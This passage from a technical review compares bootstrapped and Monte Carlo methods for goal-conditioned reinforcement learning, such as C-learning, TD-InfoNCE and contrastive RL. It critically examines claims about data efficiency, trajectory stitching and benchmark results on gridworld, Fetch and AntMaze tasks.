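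The one-step model was accurate over short horizons, but its error rose at large discounts, probably because its mistakes accumulated. Both versions of C-learning stayed accurate. They predicted future states by scoring 1,000 random states from the dataset and taking their weighted average.

The comparison has two weaknesses, one that counts against C-learning and one that favours it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the 100-step window covers only 63% of the future that C-learning predicts, so even a perfect classifier would show some error. But C-learning's prediction is an average of real states, so it can't stray far from the data as a one-step model's predictions can. A robot with a regular gait also has nearly the same long-run average state wherever it starts, because the observations leave out how far it has travelled. With a large discount factor, a classifier that rated all states equally likely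 might therefore seem accurate too. The test is evidence for C-learning over repeated one-step prediction, but it gives little evidence about whether bootstrapping helps, because the Monte Carlo version also did well and the policy being evaluated was the one that collected the data.

### A claim of 1,500 times less data

The 2023 TD-InfoNCE paper makes the largest claims. Zheng and colleagues compared four methods in a 5-by-5 gridworld with five actions (up, down, left, right and stay), using data from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random. They measured the average absolute difference between predicted and true probabilities over all states, actions and future states.

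With 100,000 transitions, all three bootstrapped methods had lower errors than Monte Carlo InfoNCE. TD-InfoNCE converged faster than C-learning and about as fast as the successor representation. The researchers then varied the dataset from 1,000 to 10 million transitions and trained each method for 50,000 gradient steps. With the full 10 million, TD-InfoNCE had a 25% lower error than the next best method. It also matched the other methods' final errors with far less data:

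| Method trained on 10 million transitions | Transitions TD-InfoNCE needed for the same error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo InfoNCE | 6,500 | about 1,500 |
| C-learning | 77,000 | about 130 |
| Successor representation | 520,000 | about 20 |

(Zheng and colleagues give the grid 125 states. A 5-by-5 grid has 25 cells, which is also the count in the C-learning paper, so 125 is probably the number of state-action pairs.)

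The methods were evaluated on the same uniform random policy that collected the data, and the bootstrapped methods also sampled their next actions from that policy, so none of these ratios measures off-policy correction. Monte Carlo InfoNCE was therefore estimating the right distribution, and in principle its error should have gone to zero with more data.

The result also seems to conflict with the 2020 test, where Monte Carlo and bootstrapped C-learning were about equal on-policy in a grid of the same size. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they used different losses, training lengths and error measures. The error measure alone can make a large difference. After "short" in the five-state example, the true probabilities are 0.1 for B and 0.9 for G. A prediction of 0.2 and 0.8 has almost the same absolute error as one of 0.001 and 0.999, but the second has ten times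 the KL divergence.

### Why the ratios are so large

All three ratios have the same numerator, 10 million, which is the size of the largest dataset in the experiment. This is a problem because every method's error had levelled off above zero by that point, and where the curve is flat, a small difference in error corresponds to a very large difference in data.

Suppose that two methods learn from data equally well, and each has an error of $0.2/\sqrt n$ after $n$ transitions, plus a fixed amount that data can't remove. Let the fixed amount be 0.010 for one method and 0.0075 for the other. These numbers are invented, but they show how the ratio behaves:

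| Largest dataset tested | Transitions the better method needs to match it | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,500 | 180 times |
| 10 million | 6,100 | 1,600 times |
| 100 million | 6,300 | 16,000 times |

Each tenfold increase in the size of the largest dataset makes the apparent saving almost ten times larger, although the methods haven't changed. The source of the fixed part of the error therefore matters a lot.

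A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the error of Monte Carlo InfoNCE. With 10 million transitions, each of the 125 state-action pairs occurs about 80,000 times. Counting how often each cell follows a given pair would estimate a probability of 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.0007, or somewhat more because neighbouring futures overlap. TD-InfoNCE needed only about 52 transitions per pair to match the error of the Monte Carlo loss. Training with the Monte Carlo loss must therefore have left most of the information in its data unused.

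The fixed number of gradient steps is one plausible reason. If the gridworld runs used batches of 256, as the control experiments did, 50,000 steps draw 12.8 million transitions. That is little more than one pass through the largest dataset, but about 2,000 passes through a dataset of 6,500. The rescaling of weights described earlier could also have left a permanent error in the Monte Carlo estimate when trajectories were short.

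The comparisons among the bootstrapped methods are even harder to interpret as differences in data efficiency. If fully trained with a table, all three would reach essentially the same answer from the same dataset, so the factors of 130 and 20 must mostly reflect how quickly and smoothly each method trains. A longer run or a different learning rate could change both numbers.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to sampled transitions, but they tested this with known transition probabilities only for the successor representation. The test also doesn't separate error due to a finite dataset from error due to noisy updates. A table with a fixed learning rate keeps moving towards the most recently sampled transitions, so its error would level off above zero even with unlimited data.

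I expect the ranking of the methods to be more reliable than the ratios, because TD-InfoNCE also had the lowest error on the largest dataset. Training every method until its error stopped falling would measure data efficiency more fairly, and testing off-policy estimation would require a second policy.

Later measurements haven't shown whether TD-InfoNCE keeps its lead over Monte Carlo learning once training time is no longer a limit. Farebrother and colleagues' 2025 off-policy test compared ways of training a generative model, and the 2026 study of forward-backward representations compared two versions of that method in a three-state environment.

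### How much data can bootstrapping save?

Theory gives a more reliable idea of the possible savings, at least for tables and on-policy data. Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, worked out exactly how the two errors compare for large datasets. For a state $s$, the ratio of the mean squared errors approaches

$$\frac{\text{error of TD}}{\text{error of Monte Carlo}}\;\to\;\sum_{s'}\mu_s(s')\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[N(s\to s')]}{\mathbb{E}[N(s')]},$$

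where $N(s')$ counts all visits to $s'$ in a trajectory and $N(s\to s')$ counts only those that come after a visit to $s$. The weights $\mu_s(s')$ add up to one. They are largest for states that trajectories from $s$ visit often and where the next step is most uncertain.

The fraction is small if most trajectories that reach $s'$ don't pass through $s$. TD then has many more trajectories to pool. Cheikhi and Russo call the weighted average the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. In the earlier example with ten trajectories through "long" and 1,000 more that start at C, all the uncertainty is at C, so the coefficient is $10/1{,}010$, or about 0.01. This matches the squared ratio of the standard errors, $(0.014/0.14)^2 = 0.01$.

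The formula also implies a rough limit on how much data TD can save. Every visit to $s$ counts as coming after a visit to $s$, so pooling can't reduce the uncertainty in the step taken at $s$ itself. If each step of a trajectory adds about the same uncertainty, TD can reduce the data needed by at most a factor equal to the average trajectory length. If the discount is treated as a chance of stopping at each step, the average length is 10 steps with $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 with $\gamma=0.99$. A genuine 1,500-fold saving would need an average length of at least 1,500 steps, or uncertainty concentrated in a few shared states.

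In Cheikhi and Russo's example of such concentration, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout. If 5% of visitors click through and 2% of those buy, almost all the uncertainty lies at the checkout, where TD pools data from visitors to every version. By their formula, TD's mean squared error is about 35 times smaller than that of Monte Carlo estimation. If every version had its own checkout, the two methods would give identical estimates.

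TD's advantage over Monte Carlo can be even larger when estimating the difference between two values, which an agent needs to choose an action. Cheikhi and Russo simulated a process with 120 layers of five states, using 2,000 trajectories per run. TD's mean squared error was about 5 times smaller than Monte Carlo's for a single value and up to 100 times smaller for the difference. Once two trajectories have reached a common state, TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both, so any error in that estimate cancels out in the difference. Monte Carlo estimates the two futures separately, and its error in the difference keeps growing with the horizon. The gridworld studies measured errors in probabilities, not in differences between actions, so they may understate this benefit.

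### Goals that are rarely reached

TD saves the most data when goals are rarely reached. In a corridor where the agent advances from each cell with probability 0.5 and otherwise drops out, the chance of getting through ten cells is about 1 in 1,000. To estimate that chance with a relative standard error of 10%, Monte Carlo learning needs about 102,000 trajectories from the first cell, or some 200,000 transitions. TD can estimate the ten step probabilities separately and multiply them, which takes 1,000 transitions per cell, or 10,000 in all. With twenty cells, Monte Carlo learning needs 210 million transitions and TD needs 40,000.

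These savings come from trajectories that start beyond the first cell. If all trajectories start in the first cell, they can reach a later cell only by passing through the earlier ones. The product of the ten estimated probabilities is then exactly the fraction of trajectories that get through, so TD saves nothing.

*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves that the amount of data Monte Carlo estimation needs can grow exponentially with the number of states $n$, while the relative variance of least-squares TD grows no faster than $n^3$. Least-squares TD solves the bootstrapped equations exactly instead of taking gradient steps. The result requires data with starts from every state, and moves between neighbouring states must stay reasonably likely, even if the whole journey is very unlikely. In the paper's simulated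 chains, each move to a neighbour has a probability of at least 13%.

So savings of a thousandfold or more are possible, but a 5-by-5 grid is a poor test for them, because a random walk reaches every cell fairly easily and an average absolute error gives hardly any weight to rare states. But an agent trying to reach a distant goal has to compare the small probabilities of rare states.

All of this theory relies on different trajectories visiting the same states. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a table with one entry per image would have no data to pool across trajectories. Cheikhi and Russo similarly note that the benefit disappears when states include too much of the past, for example if the checkout page records which version the visitor came from. With images, pooling depends on whether the network treats similar situations alike.

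The same generalisation can also reduce accuracy. A network may assign a state the value of another that merely resembles it, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to the states that lead there. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) calls this leakage and describes a case where the error would have minimal effect on other states under Monte Carlo updates. With a neural network, either method can therefore be more accurate, even on-policy.

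## Does bootstrapping produce policies that reach goals more often?

Bootstrapping sometimes produces policies that reach goals more often, but hardly any published comparisons change only the bootstrapping. More accurate predictions don't guarantee a better policy, because an agent only needs its critic to rank actions correctly. In the five-state example, Q-learning with relabelled goals gets every density ratio wrong and still picks the right action at A. Answering the question therefore requires testing whether agents reach their goals.

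### C-learning on simulated robots

In 2020, Eysenbach and colleagues tested C-learning on simulated control tasks, which ranged from moving a Sawyer robot arm to a chosen point (6-dimensional) to handling a pen (45-dimensional). They compared it with four versions of goal-conditioned Q-learning that differed in how they chose goals for training. One did no relabelling, and another used half next states and half random states. The other two used hindsight experience replay (HER), replacing either all or half of the goals with the final state of the trajectory. They scored each method by the distance between the commanded goal and the state at the end of the episode.

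C-learning roughly matched the best baseline on the simpler tasks and did much better on the Sawyer tasks where the arm has to move an object. The learned policies regrasped objects and made fine adjustments, behaviors that usually require a carefully designed reward.

All four baselines also bootstrap, so the result favours C-learning's loss over Q-learning's but doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. For pushing a puck and opening a drawer, the researchers used the mixed loss rather than pure bootstrapping, so some of C-learning's best results depended on recorded future states.

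### Monte Carlo learning catches up

In their 2022 paper on contrastive RL, Eysenbach and colleagues made the comparison that was missing in 2020. They used two mazes and four robot arm tasks: reaching and pushing with a Fetch arm, and pushing and bin picking with a Sawyer arm. Each arm task had two versions, one with the positions of the robot and objects as input and one with camera images. An arm succeeded if it came within 5 cm of the goal. Each experiment used five random seeds.

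Contrastive RL, which learns from recorded futures without bootstrapping, beat a bootstrapped HER baseline on most tasks. With positions as input, it was the only method in the main comparison to solve bin picking, in which the arm must lift an object out of one bin and place it in another. Its success rate stayed below 50% on the image versions of the Sawyer tasks, but the baselines made no progress on them.

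The comparison with C-learning was much closer. C-learning beat the NCE version of contrastive RL on three tasks and did worse on others. The InfoNCE version, also Monte Carlo, beat the NCE version on three tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the NCE version is much simpler than C-learning and tends to perform slightly better. These results appear only as learning curves, and they are mixed enough to be closer to a tie than to a win for either method.

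A critic that evaluates the recorded behaviour instead of the current policy still does well, partly because these agents collect their own data. That behaviour therefore improves along with the policy.

An ablation in the same paper suggests that mixing data from different commanded goals did little harm on these tasks. The proof that contrastive RL improves the policy requires a filter that discards a training example if the recorded actions would have had a very different probability had the agent been pursuing the state it actually reached. With this filter, each round of training can lower the expected reward by at most $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest relative difference allowed. In the experiments, filtering sometimes made performance worse, so the researchers left it out. Because filtering also throws away data, the ablation shows only that removing the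 mixing this way wasn't worth the lost data, and the mixing may still do some harm.

Contrastive RL also trains quickly. On a single TPUv2 chip, it processed 1,100 batches per second with positions as input and 105 with images, compared with 28 for DrQ, an image-based Q-learning method. The paper gives no speed for C-learning, so these figures don't show how much time bootstrapping adds.

### Adding the two losses

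The most consistent method in the 2022 comparison combined C-learning and contrastive RL by adding C-learning's loss to the Monte Carlo NCE loss. It ranked among the best methods throughout.

Adding the losses doubles the weight on random states as negatives, so the best density ratio is the average of the bootstrapped target and the Monte Carlo ratio. The sum is the mixed loss from the 2020 paper with $\lambda=0.5$, which barely ranks "short" above "long" in the five-state example. On a fixed dataset, a second decision like the one at B would reverse the order.

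The implementation needs some care. With $\gamma=0.99$, next states have a weight of 0.01 as positives and recorded future states have a weight of 1. If half of a 256-example batch went to each kind, the next states would contribute almost nothing, and the batch would be worth only about 130 equally weighted examples. Eysenbach and colleagues instead draw each positive from a mixture:

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2-\gamma}\,p(s'=x\mid s,a)+\frac{1}{2-\gamma}\,p^\beta(x\mid s,a),$$

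and multiply the loss by $2-\gamma$. All 256 examples then count equally, and on average between two and three of them are next states.

Using the rest of the batch as negatives, as contrastive RL does, lowered the combined method's performance. The researchers suspect that this unbalanced the gradients because some goals then appeared as negatives but not as weighted positives.

The combined method's success is the best evidence from 2022 that bootstrapping helps when an agent collects its own data. But its bootstrapped half also estimates the future of the policy pursuing the queried goal, whereas contrastive RL averages over commanded goals. Either change could have contributed to the method's success.

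### Harder Fetch tasks

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested TD-InfoNCE on four Fetch tasks: reaching, pushing, picking up and placing an object, and sliding a puck to a target. Each task had one version with positions as input and one with 64-by-64-pixel images. The baselines included the two Monte Carlo versions of contrastive RL, DDPG with HER (another bootstrapped Q-learning method), and goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which imitates actions that led to the goal. The strongest baseline was quasimetric RL (QRL), which learns a distance between states that can be longer in one direction than the other.

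TD-InfoNCE matched or beat every baseline on all eight versions, with five seeds each. On the pick-and-place and sliding tasks, its median success rate was twice that of the strongest baseline. In the image versions of these two tasks, only TD-InfoNCE had more than a negligible success rate.

The factor of two should be read with caution because it summarises only four task versions. In two of them the baselines almost never succeeded, so a small absolute gain would produce a large ratio. In a third, sliding with positions as input, the methods' success rates weren't clearly different, and the researchers also compared how close the object came to the goal. They acknowledge that TD-InfoNCE still performs poorly on the hardest image-based tasks.

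This is still one of the fairer comparisons between bootstrapped and Monte Carlo learning. One baseline uses the same softmax loss without bootstrapping, and all methods used the same network size and a batch size of 256. But TD-InfoNCE's critic receives the commanded goal as a separate input. Zheng and colleagues also chose its settings using two of the test tasks, pushing and sliding with positions as input, while mostly keeping the 2022 settings for contrastive RL. The main comparison leaves out C-learning, as well as the combined method, which had been among the most successful a year earlier.

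When the observations were then corrupted with a probability of 0.1, TD-InfoNCE kept its high success rates on the tasks with positions as input, while QRL's fell sharply. This is expected, because QRL's derivation assumes that an action always has the same result, whereas TD-InfoNCE estimates probabilities. But Monte Carlo contrastive RL also estimates probabilities, and the noise test didn't include it. The test is therefore evidence for estimating probabilities rather than distances, but not for bootstrapping.

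### AntMaze: a gain that disappears in large mazes

Bootstrapping should matter most with a fixed dataset. The usual early test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal. Each maze comes with two datasets, which for the medium and large mazes are "play" data, collected with hand-picked goals, and "diverse" data, collected with random ones.

Zheng and colleagues compared TD-InfoNCE with QRL, contrastive RL and several other methods. The table adds the two-critic results that Eysenbach and colleagues reported for contrastive RL in 2022. The table also includes implicit Q-learning (IQL), a bootstrapped method that doesn't relabel goals. All numbers are success rates in per cent.

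| Maze and dataset | TD-InfoNCE | Contrastive RL, 5 critics | Contrastive RL, 2 critics | QRL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 84.9 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 91.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 86.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 | 76.5 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 82.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 47.0 | 48.6 | 41.6 | 52.9 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 55.6 | 54.1 | 49.3 | 51.5 | 47.5 |

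In the medium mazes, TD-InfoNCE scores 14.2 and 10.5 points higher than five-critic contrastive RL. With five seeds per method, these gaps are about nine and six times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. In the large mazes, the differences are −1.6 and 1.5 points, both smaller than their standard errors.

Zheng and colleagues don't explain why the gain disappears, but the baseline seems to be part of the reason. They copied the contrastive RL results from the 2022 paper, using the version that trains five critics and takes the lowest score. Going from two critics to five raised success in the large mazes by 7.0 and 4.8 points but made little difference elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues don't mention such an ensemble for TD-InfoNCE. Against the two-critic version, TD-InfoNCE leads in the large mazes by 5.4 and 6.3 points, about two standard errors each.

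Eysenbach and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the key to solving harder offline tasks may be more capacity rather than TD learning. The ensemble result fits that idea but doesn't establish it, because taking the minimum of five critics also makes the policy less likely to choose actions rare in the data.

The baseline explains only part of the change, since even against two critics the lead in the large mazes is about half the lead in the medium ones. Another possible cause is that TD-InfoNCE's vectors have unit length, which keeps its scores between −1 and 1 unless the implementation has a temperature. Along a fixed route, each additional step to the goal lowers the log density by $-\log\gamma$, or about 0.01 with $\gamma=0.99$. Without a temperature, the scores can therefore cover only about 200 steps. For longer routes the differences in score have to be smaller, which makes it harder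 to tell a good action from a slightly worse one. Contrastive RL's scores have no such limit, because the 2022 implementation doesn't normalise its vectors (the researchers found that normalising them hurt performance).

Bootstrapping is also slower and more prone to error for distant goals, so a recorded trajectory may be a better source of information about them even if it took a poor route. The table does not show which of these causes matters most.

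The gain in the medium mazes isn't purely an effect of bootstrapping either. The 2022 offline results come from the NCE version of contrastive RL, whereas TD-InfoNCE uses a softmax, which Zheng and colleagues credit for TD-InfoNCE's advantage over C-learning. The two methods also used different networks and cloning penalties, and contrastive RL used a larger batch in the medium mazes (1,024 rather than 256).

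Comparisons with other bootstrapped methods are also mixed. Five-critic contrastive RL beats IQL by 9.0 and 6.6 points in the large mazes, but IQL lacks goal relabelling, so this is weak evidence that bootstrapping hurts performance. Zheng and colleagues count TD-InfoNCE as matching or beating every baseline on five of the six datasets. Its average success rate is the highest on four, but it trails IQL in the U-shaped maze and QRL in the large maze with play data.

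### Monte Carlo learning at larger scale

By 2026, researchers were using Monte Carlo contrastive learning to train much larger models. PRTS, a robot model that Zhang and colleagues released that April, starts from a vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of its contrastive loss by training a second model without it and fine-tuning both in the same way on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They then tested both models on harder variants of the tasks without further training:

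| Test | Success without contrastive loss | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, average | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus (changes in camera, lighting, robot position and so on), average | 76.5% | 81.4% |
| LIBERO-Pro, object positions swapped | 13.8% | 24.3% |
| LIBERO-Pro, new instructions | 20.1% | 31.5% |

The loss clearly helped in unfamiliar situations, although success fell by 2.2 points when LIBERO-Pro changed the appearance and size of objects. In 20 trials of each of 11 tasks on a real two-armed robot, PRTS succeeded 95.9% of the time, compared with 85.5% for π0.5, a leading robot model.

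Zhang and colleagues compared contrastive training with no contrastive training, so their results don't show that the Monte Carlo loss is better than a bootstrapped one. Bootstrapping is also less useful for PRTS because PRTS learns from expert demonstrations. The final robot policy starts from representations that the contrastive loss helped shape and imitates demonstrations, rather than searching for the action with the highest critic score.

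Zhang and colleagues also give scale as a reason for choosing contrastive RL. They cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues that trained contrastive RL networks with more than 1,000 layers, and they write that regression-based TD losses provide no useful learning signal at that depth. But contrastive RL differs from those TD methods in two ways, since it uses classification instead of regression and doesn't bootstrap. C-learning and TD-InfoNCE bootstrap with classification losses, so the failure of regression at that depth doesn't imply that they would fail too.

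Classification may be the more important change. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study led by Jesse Farebrother, which found that classification losses scale better than regression in deep reinforcement learning. That study used bootstrapped targets but didn't test contrastive losses, so it is still unknown how deep a TD-InfoNCE network can usefully be.

The Monte Carlo estimate may also be the right one for exploration. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) reward an agent for reaching states from which its future is hard to predict. They define that future using the trajectories in the replay buffer, so their method requires an estimate of the recorded behaviour. They tested it with five seeds per method on two mazes and a bin-picking task from JaxGCRL, a collection of simulated goal-reaching environments. Their agent visited more distinct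 states than agents trained with three established exploration methods, but the experiments did not measure how often it reached a commanded goal.

### The comparisons that are missing

OGBench would be a natural place to repeat the AntMaze comparison. Its reference results include contrastive RL but neither C-learning nor TD-InfoNCE. The main experiments in the 2026 studies of PRTS and exploration also lack a bootstrapped contrastive baseline.

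A fair offline test would train TD-InfoNCE and Monte Carlo InfoNCE with the same networks, batch size, cloning penalty and number of critics. It would also give the commanded goal to both methods' critics or to neither, and use several maze sizes. None of the studies above did this, so it is unclear how much of the 10-to-14-point lead in the medium mazes comes from bootstrapping and how much from the other changes.

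For agents that collect their own data, the obvious missing comparison is between TD-InfoNCE and the combined NCE and C-learning method. A softmax version of the combination would be worth including, since Monte Carlo InfoNCE and TD-InfoNCE can share a critic in the same way. The comparison with regression losses leaves open whether bootstrapping limits scaling. Running all three methods in JaxGCRL with increasingly deep networks would test this.

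## Is bootstrapping needed to join pieces of different trajectories?

Researchers call it stitching when an agent reaches a goal by joining parts of different trajectories. With a table of values, a bootstrapped loss can do this and a Monte Carlo loss cannot. It is less clear whether bootstrapping is needed with a neural network, because a network gives similar scores to similar states and may connect trajectories that never meet.

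### Two trajectories that cross

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, illustrate the problem with two trajectories that share one state. With simpler labels, one trajectory goes from P through M to Q, the other goes from R through M to T, and each stays where it ends. The task is to get from P to T. Neither trajectory does this, but the first contains the route from P to M and the second contains the route from M to T.

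Monte Carlo positives come from the same trajectory, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the positive for the step from P to M is M 10% of the time and Q 90% of the time, but never T. T is sometimes drawn as a random negative, so every example that pairs this step with T lowers that pair's score. With a tabular estimator, the pair's estimated value therefore goes to zero.

C-learning needs only the separate transitions. From the transition out of M, the critic learns that the action towards T has a value of 1 when T is the goal. A target policy commanded to reach T picks that action at M, so the backup gives the step from P to M a value of $0.9\times1=0.9$. When T is sampled as a random state, it now counts as a weighted positive as well as a negative.

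This works because the next action comes from the target policy. The recorded action after the step from P to M always leads towards Q, so bootstrapping from recorded actions would leave the value for T at zero. In a table, bootstrapping from recorded actions joins two trajectories only if they share an action as well as a state. The bootstrapped target in *Geometric Time Score Estimators* is meant to capture links between trajectories, but it also uses recorded actions, so in a table it would need the trajectories to share both. An averaged policy that takes each exit from M half the time would give a value of 0.45.

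### Tests in a gridworld

Zheng and colleagues tested this mechanism in their 5-by-5 gridworld. They collected 20,000 transitions along Z-shaped paths, then asked the agent to reach goals on the same edge of the grid as its starting cell. No recorded trajectory connected these starts and goals. After 50,000 gradient steps, TD-InfoNCE reached the goals along C-shaped routes made from parts of different Z-shaped paths, but Monte Carlo contrastive RL did not.

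The second test used datasets of the same size in which every trajectory had the same start and goal, but 95% took a long path and 5% a short one. TD-InfoNCE took the short path, while contrastive RL took the long one. The results of both tests are drawings of the learned routes for a few pairs of start and goal, without success rates.

The Z-shaped paths are stronger evidence than the shortcut, because there the Monte Carlo loss has no positive pair from which to learn the route. In the shortcut test, if the short path takes 4 steps and the long one 12, and they part at a single action, an exact Monte Carlo critic with $\gamma=0.9$ would value the two actions at 0.73 and 0.31. A policy that maximizes this value should therefore take the shortcut, however rare it is in the data. Contrastive RL probably failed because it learned poorly from rare examples, or because the free factor in InfoNCE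 distorted the comparison between actions. Zheng and colleagues themselves present the result as an advantage in data efficiency.

### Two problems with one name

"Stitching" covers two problems that often occur together. One is estimating the value of a policy that behaves differently from the policy that collected the data. The other is handling a combination of start and goal that never occurred in training.

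In the original five-state example, some recorded trajectories go from A through B to G, so the combination is familiar. Monte Carlo learning still undervalues "short" because the target policy acts differently at B. The shortcut test also uses a familiar combination. Conversely, an agent can practise with its current policy and then receive a goal it has never pursued from its present state.

Bootstrapping directly addresses the difference in policy, but it helps with new combinations only where trajectories meet, which they rarely do outside small grids. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which almost never does. For the fly, as for camera images, even bootstrapping depends on a network that treats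 similar states alike, and such a network might also join trajectories when trained on Monte Carlo targets.

### Moving boxes

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this idea on a grid where an agent picks up boxes and puts them down to match a target arrangement. They compared contrastive RL, C-learning and deep Q-learning (DQN), the last two in both bootstrapped and Monte Carlo versions. Each agent collected 500 million transitions of its own, and most results are averages over five random seeds.

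In the "Quarters" task, the agent practises moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one, and is then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. It has practised both halves of this move and has seen the starting and target arrangements, but never as a pair. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call this exact stitching, and it corresponds to the crossing trajectories.

With one box on a 6-by-6 board, bootstrapped DQN was nearly perfect in both practice and testing, while contrastive RL and Monte Carlo C-learning did much worse in testing than in practice. With more boxes, only DQN still succeeded at a meaningful rate, and with four boxes it too fell to 0%. One cause was that agents moved a box into the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement they had never seen. Bootstrapping can join two familiar routes, but it doesn't prevent agents from leaving those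 routes in this way.

This supports the usual view but doesn't isolate the effect of bootstrapping. DQN also differs from the other two methods in its loss and its use of a reward, and the comparison left out bootstrapped C-learning.

The results were different on the "Few-to-Many" task, where some boxes already stand on their targets during training but none do in the test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call this generalised stitching, because the training trajectories have no common waypoint that would connect the test's start to its goal. With three boxes, one already in place during training, every method except Monte Carlo DQN did almost as well in the test as in training. The researchers attribute Monte Carlo DQN's weak result to poor exploration. Contrastive RL still did well when training required moving three boxes and the test required moving four.

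So Monte Carlo methods can handle some new combinations, though it is unclear how new they were. The design controls where the boxes start and which goals the agent receives, but not what the agent does. An exploring agent may pick up the box that is already in place, and contrastive RL treats any later arrangement in that episode as a positive example. Its training data may therefore contain some of the combinations that the test was meant to hold out.

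Larger networks also helped. When Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the critic from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units, the difference between practice and test success shrank for both bootstrapped and Monte Carlo methods, most for contrastive RL, Monte Carlo DQN and bootstrapped C-learning. They conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between bootstrapping and Monte Carlo learning.

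That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The researchers varied the network size only in the three-box Few-to-Many task, where bootstrapping already had little advantage. It is still unknown whether a larger Monte Carlo critic would also succeed at Quarters, where the small ones failed. The agents also collected their own data, so the result may not hold for fixed datasets.

### Imitating the best recorded value

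Lei and colleagues propose GCReinSL, which trains policies by imitation without bootstrapping. A generative model (a conditional variational autoencoder) estimates how likely the recorded behaviour is to reach a goal after each action. A second model then predicts the highest of these estimates among the recorded actions in a state. It uses expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The policy receives this highest value as an extra input and imitates the actions that achieved it.

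The method assumes accurate estimates for the recorded behaviour, but those estimates don't connect different trajectories. In the crossing example, Lei and colleagues put the probability of reaching the goal from the first trajectory's start at 1/2, which is correct for an averaged policy that picks either exit at M. However, the generative model trains on goals from the same trajectory, and the recorded futures of the step from P to M never include T. The exact estimate from those futures is therefore zero, and choosing the largest recorded value cannot change it. If the method joins the trajectories, the generative model must have generalised.

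Lei and colleagues applied GCReinSL to two imitation methods, and it improved both on maze datasets designed to test stitching. It also beat earlier remedies that give recorded trajectories new goals. One of these, from Ghugare and colleagues, groups similar states to find new goals. Its agent often tried to go through walls, because two points on either side of a wall are close in space but may be far apart along any path the agent can take.

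A version of GCReinSL that uses rewards instead of goals averaged 52.7 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 29.1 for the best earlier sequence model. Two bootstrapped methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, averaged 61.9 and 72.0. (These are the best scores during training, so they aren't directly comparable with the AntMaze results in the previous section.)

### Simulating new trajectories

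Another way to get the missing positive pair is to simulate it. CauCRL, by Huang and colleagues, learns a model of the environment's transitions, runs the current policy in it, and trains contrastive RL on the simulated future states. In the crossing example, a simulation that starts at P can pass through M and continue to T. The critic then needs no bootstrapped target, but model errors can build up along the simulated path. Stopping the simulation after $H$ steps changes the distribution of positives by at most $\gamma^{H+1}$.

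CauCRL is designed for data with a hidden variable, such as the wind in the lava corridor. It assumes that this variable changes independently at every step and that similar states and actions have similar outcomes. It also needs examples of states reached by poor behaviour, because it pessimistically assumes that an action might have gone badly whenever the demonstrator chose a different one.

This pessimism can hinder stitching. If half of the recorded visits to M continue to T, then in the most pessimistic model compatible with the data, the action towards T succeeds only half the time, which lowers the value of the step from P to M from 0.9 to 0.45.

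Huang and colleagues compared CauCRL with standard contrastive RL on three navigation tasks with hidden hazards:

| Task | Contrastive RL | CauCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | 51.3% | 91.9% |
| PointMaze with swamps | 34.7% | 100% |
| AntMaze with falling rocks | 62.9% | 81.5% |

None of these tasks tests stitching. In the first two, some demonstrations follow the safe route from start to finish, so the agent only has to prefer it to the dangerous one. In AntMaze, CauCRL also trained its transition model on extra recordings of forced crossings, which showed the collisions that the demonstrator had avoided.

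### Giving distant goals similar representations

The 2025 paper by Lawson and colleagues on self-predictive representations suggests how imitation might join trajectories without any backup. Suppose an encoder gives T nearly the same vector as M because T soon follows M in the second trajectory. A policy at P told to reach T then receives almost the same input as if told to reach M, and the first trajectory shows how to get from P to M. From M, the second trajectory shows how to reach T. The vectors for T and Q must still differ enough for the policy to pick the right exit.

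Their method, BYOL-γ, trains such an encoder alongside the imitation policy. It predicts the features of a later state in the same trajectory, a geometrically distributed number of steps ahead, and also predicts backwards from the later state to the earlier one. (BYOL stands for "bootstrap your own latent". The bootstrapping here means that the encoder supplies its own target features, not that it predicts from its estimate at the next step.)

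Like contrastive RL, BYOL-γ learns a mixture of the recorded policies' futures, so its exact estimate doesn't join the crossing trajectories either. But BYOL-γ has no negative examples, so the network can place P and T close together, whereas contrastive learning pushes them apart whenever they appear in the same batch.

Lawson and colleagues prove that BYOL-γ approximates the successor representation under narrow conditions. The proof assumes a single policy, finitely many states, linear features that start out orthogonal, a uniform distribution of starting states and symmetric transitions.

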